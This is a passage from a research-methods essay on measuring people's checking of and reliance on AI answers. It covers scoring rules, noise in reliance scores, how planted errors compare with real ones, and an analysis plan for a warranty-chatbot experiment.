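| The person makes a check | Sources opened, questions asked, time on each | A log that also covers sources outside the chatbot |
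| The check reaches deciding evidence | Whether the passage that settles the question was on the screen | An error of known type and place, and a list of evidence that would expose it |
| The person notices the error | Whether they can name it | A question about what is wrong, and rules for scoring the reply |
| The final decision is right | Final answers to both right and wrong advice | An independently validated answer, and either a first answer or a matched group without AI |

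### Scoring each step

The list of deciding evidence should leave out anything that only repeats the AI's claim. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising an AI agent that operates a web browser. The agent's log listed three items as added to a takeaway order. One participant believed the log, but the order contained only two items.

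Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether the agent's result was correct and then "Why or why not?" to find out what they had noticed. Some participants who accepted a wrong result said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants often checked parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but considered that good enough. A score based on acceptance alone would count that participant's answer as a missed error.

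A study needs rules for scoring the replies. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) scored whether a code review named a bug specified in advance. It also scored whether the review included imaginary bugs, because longer reviews caught more real bugs but also invented more. A study of checking needs both scores too, because someone who lists ten suspicions about every answer will often name the real error.

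Researchers also have to decide which error counts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) treats the correctness of an answer and the location of an error as separate questions, and labels the earliest false step. In its example, a solution to a physics problem starts from the wrong height at step 2, but the answer is wrong because of a separate mistake at step 7. Someone who named step 7 would fail under this rule. A study of reliance might reasonably accept either step.

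Validating the answer to a study question can be harder than expected. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The daily price varied, and the three participants who noticed wanted to calculate the saving in different ways. Researchers should either specify the dates in a question like this or accept "not enough information" as an answer.

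Asking people for a first answer may change how they check, so a matched group without AI is sometimes the better choice. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. A control group using their usual resources did at least as well as the people using the models. Without that group, the researchers could not have told whether access to the models helped.

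### Why a weak correlation may be partly noise

Even with good measures, a strong relationship can look weak if each person sees too few wrong answers. RSR counts only cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong. With three such cases, it can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If someone keeps their right answer half the time in the long run, the standard error of their score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.29

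Two equally capable people could easily score 0.33 and 0.67.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Low reliability shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of effort × reliability of RSR)

If effort has a reliability of 0.8 and RSR has a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 between them will appear as about 0.24. The table shows how the observed correlation rises when RSR is measured on more cases. The calculations start from an assumed reliability of 0.3 for three cases and use the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to predict the reliability of a longer test. The last column shows the number of people needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation at the 5 percent significance level.

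| Cases per person | Standard error | Reliability of RSR | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 129 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 83 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 60 |
| 28 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 47 |

Getting 12 cases takes 80 questions per person if the AI is wrong on a quarter of the questions and people's first answers are right on 60 percent of those. An AI that is wrong half the time would reduce this to 40, but few people would keep using it in ordinary life.

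Several of the experiments on checking showed each person three or fewer wrong AI answers, so noise may have hidden real differences between people. But we would also see a weak correlation if effort made little difference. Researchers can estimate the noise by comparing people's scores on odd- and even-numbered questions, or by testing the same people twice. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) retested 92 people on a questionnaire after one week and 122 after two. Researchers need to check behavioural measures of reliance in the same way.

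### Are planted errors like real ones?

Researchers who plant errors know exactly what is wrong and where, but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the AI's own. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to confirm that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They compared these bugs with ones that ChatGPT had made itself and that human raters had spotted.

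The planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones and more severe on average. This challenges the assumption that planted errors are too easy, but the comparison is biased because the set included only natural bugs that someone had already caught. The contractors had also tried to make their bugs subtle, and a less careful procedure could produce obvious ones.

Planted errors can also differ in kind from the errors a model makes on its own. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) planted calculation errors in a model's solutions to mathematical problems, then examined 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had produced unaided. Only seven contained calculation errors of the planted kind. A person who caught every planted error might therefore still miss most of the model's own.

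Planted errors can look realistic to experts and still be less varied than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84 percent of the model's imitations for students' work. About two-thirds of the imitations contained one of two tidy types of bug, while the students' real mistakes were more varied. Researchers who have a model write their planted errors could end up with a similarly narrow set, so they should compare planted errors with real ones by type and by how often people catch them.

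How often the AI is wrong also matters, because people tend to miss targets more when they are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling cases missed more than half of the targets when 10 percent of cases were targets, and raised false alarms on more than half of the non-targets when 90 percent of cases were targets. If the AI is wrong more often in a study than in ordinary use, people may therefore seem better at catching errors, and worse at accepting right answers, than they would be in ordinary use.

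People also become less willing to use an AI after seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for a chance to use the AI and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The experiment measured use rather than checking, but someone who expects more errors has more reason to check.

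Researchers can use an AI's real errors instead, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did in their final study. But they chose the tasks so that half of the results were wrong, which means the error rate was still artificial. Real errors also make it harder to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A reasonable compromise is to model most planted errors on real ones, include some real errors for comparison, and give a separate group a much lower error rate.

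### An analysis plan for one experiment

Suppose 200 people each answer 24 questions about whether a warranty covers some damage. For each question, they see a chatbot's answer and can open the warranty before deciding. Two specialists determine the correct answers from the warranties alone. The researchers prepare two chatbot answers to each question, one that is right and one that is wrong because it misreads a particular clause.

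For each person, the researchers randomly choose eight questions on which the chatbot is wrong. They also randomise how long the person must wait to check an answer. The warranty opens immediately for half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, and after 30 seconds for the rest. The document is the same either way. The log records whether the person opens it, how long they read it, not counting the wait, and whether the deciding clause appears on the screen. After giving a final answer, the person explains what, if anything, was wrong with the chatbot's answer.

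A random half of the participants also give a first answer before seeing the chatbot's, so that the researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR and see whether asking for a first answer changes how people check. Another group answers without the chatbot.

The main model predicts whether a person accepts the chatbot's answer:

Z[P(accept)] = a + b₁E + b₂W + b₃(E × W)

E is effort, such as minutes spent reading the warranty. W is 1 if the chatbot is wrong and 0 if it is right. Z is the same conversion used to calculate d′, and the full model also gives each person and question its own baseline. An extra minute changes the acceptance of right answers by b₁ and of wrong answers by b₁ + b₃, both on the Z scale. The interaction, b₃, is the difference between these two effects. Substituting the model into the formula for d′ gives

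d′ = −(b₂ + b₃E)

Each extra minute changes d′ by −b₃. If b₃ is negative, people who spend longer are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If b₁ is negative and b₃ is zero, they are more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart.

The table shows why the average effect of effort can't distinguish these results. It compares a starting point with three invented outcomes of more checking, giving right and wrong answers equal weight.

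| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average acceptance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 60% | 75% | 1.03 |
| More sceptical | 80% | 43% | 61.5% | 1.02 |
| Catches more errors | 90% | 33% | 61.5% | 1.72 |
| Improves on both | 97% | 53% | 75% | 1.81 |

Average acceptance falls by 13.5 points whether people become more sceptical or reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. It doesn't change when they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. A model without the interaction could not distinguish the first two outcomes and might find no effect in the third.

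When people choose how much effort to put into checking, an interaction with effort could still arise because doubt led them to check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged AI-written statements about what a piece of code should do.

| AI's statement | Average time when judged correctly | Average time when judged incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
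| Right | 103.4 seconds | 108.4 seconds |
| Wrong | 123.0 seconds | 97.1 seconds |

Spending longer went with better judgments only when the statement was wrong, which is the kind of interaction the model is designed to detect. But in 18 of the 29 cases where programmers thought a statement was wrong, they tested it with a counterexample, and in 14 of those 18 they were typically confirming a judgment they had already made. They may therefore have spent some of the extra time after finding the error.

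The researchers should therefore fit the model again, replacing E with a variable that is 1 when the warranty opens immediately and 0 when it opens after a delay. Since they randomised both the delay and the chatbot's correctness, b₃ estimates how quicker checking affects discrimination. They should use a separate model to test whether the faster link made people check more. If it did, they can estimate the effect per extra check in the same way as with randomised encouragement, unless the wait irritates people and makes them distrust the chatbot.

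This analysis uses every decision instead of giving each person a noisy score. It would compare about 800 decisions on wrong answers with the fast link to about 800 with the slow one. The 95 percent interval for the difference in acceptance would be about plus or minus 5 points, ignoring similarities between decisions by the same person.

The other measures could show where checks fail. Suppose people open the warranty for 900 of the 1,600 wrong answers, the deciding clause appears on the screen in 700 of those cases, people name the error in 350, and they give the right final answer in 320. Of those 900 checks, the largest group of failures is the 350 in which the clause was on the screen but the person didn't notice the contradiction. Making the warranty open faster wouldn't fix that, but a clearer layout might.

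### Which conclusions would follow?

If the faster link increased checking and b₃ was clearly negative, the researchers could conclude that easier access to the warranties helped people tell this chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. If checking increased but b₃ stayed close to zero, with a narrow interval, the extra checks did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If the link barely changed how often people checked, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether checking helps.

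The estimate per extra check would apply only to checks that people make when the warranty opens quickly but skip when it opens slowly. The experiment also couldn't reliably rank participants, because each would see only eight wrong answers and RSR would count even fewer.

The result also might not hold for medical advice, where there may be no single document that settles the question, or for a chatbot that makes one mistake in a hundred. The researchers could partly test the effect of rarer errors by giving another 800 people only two wrong answers each, which would provide the same 1,600 decisions on wrong answers. But people would still know they were in an experiment, and 24 questions are too few to show how their checking changes over months of use.
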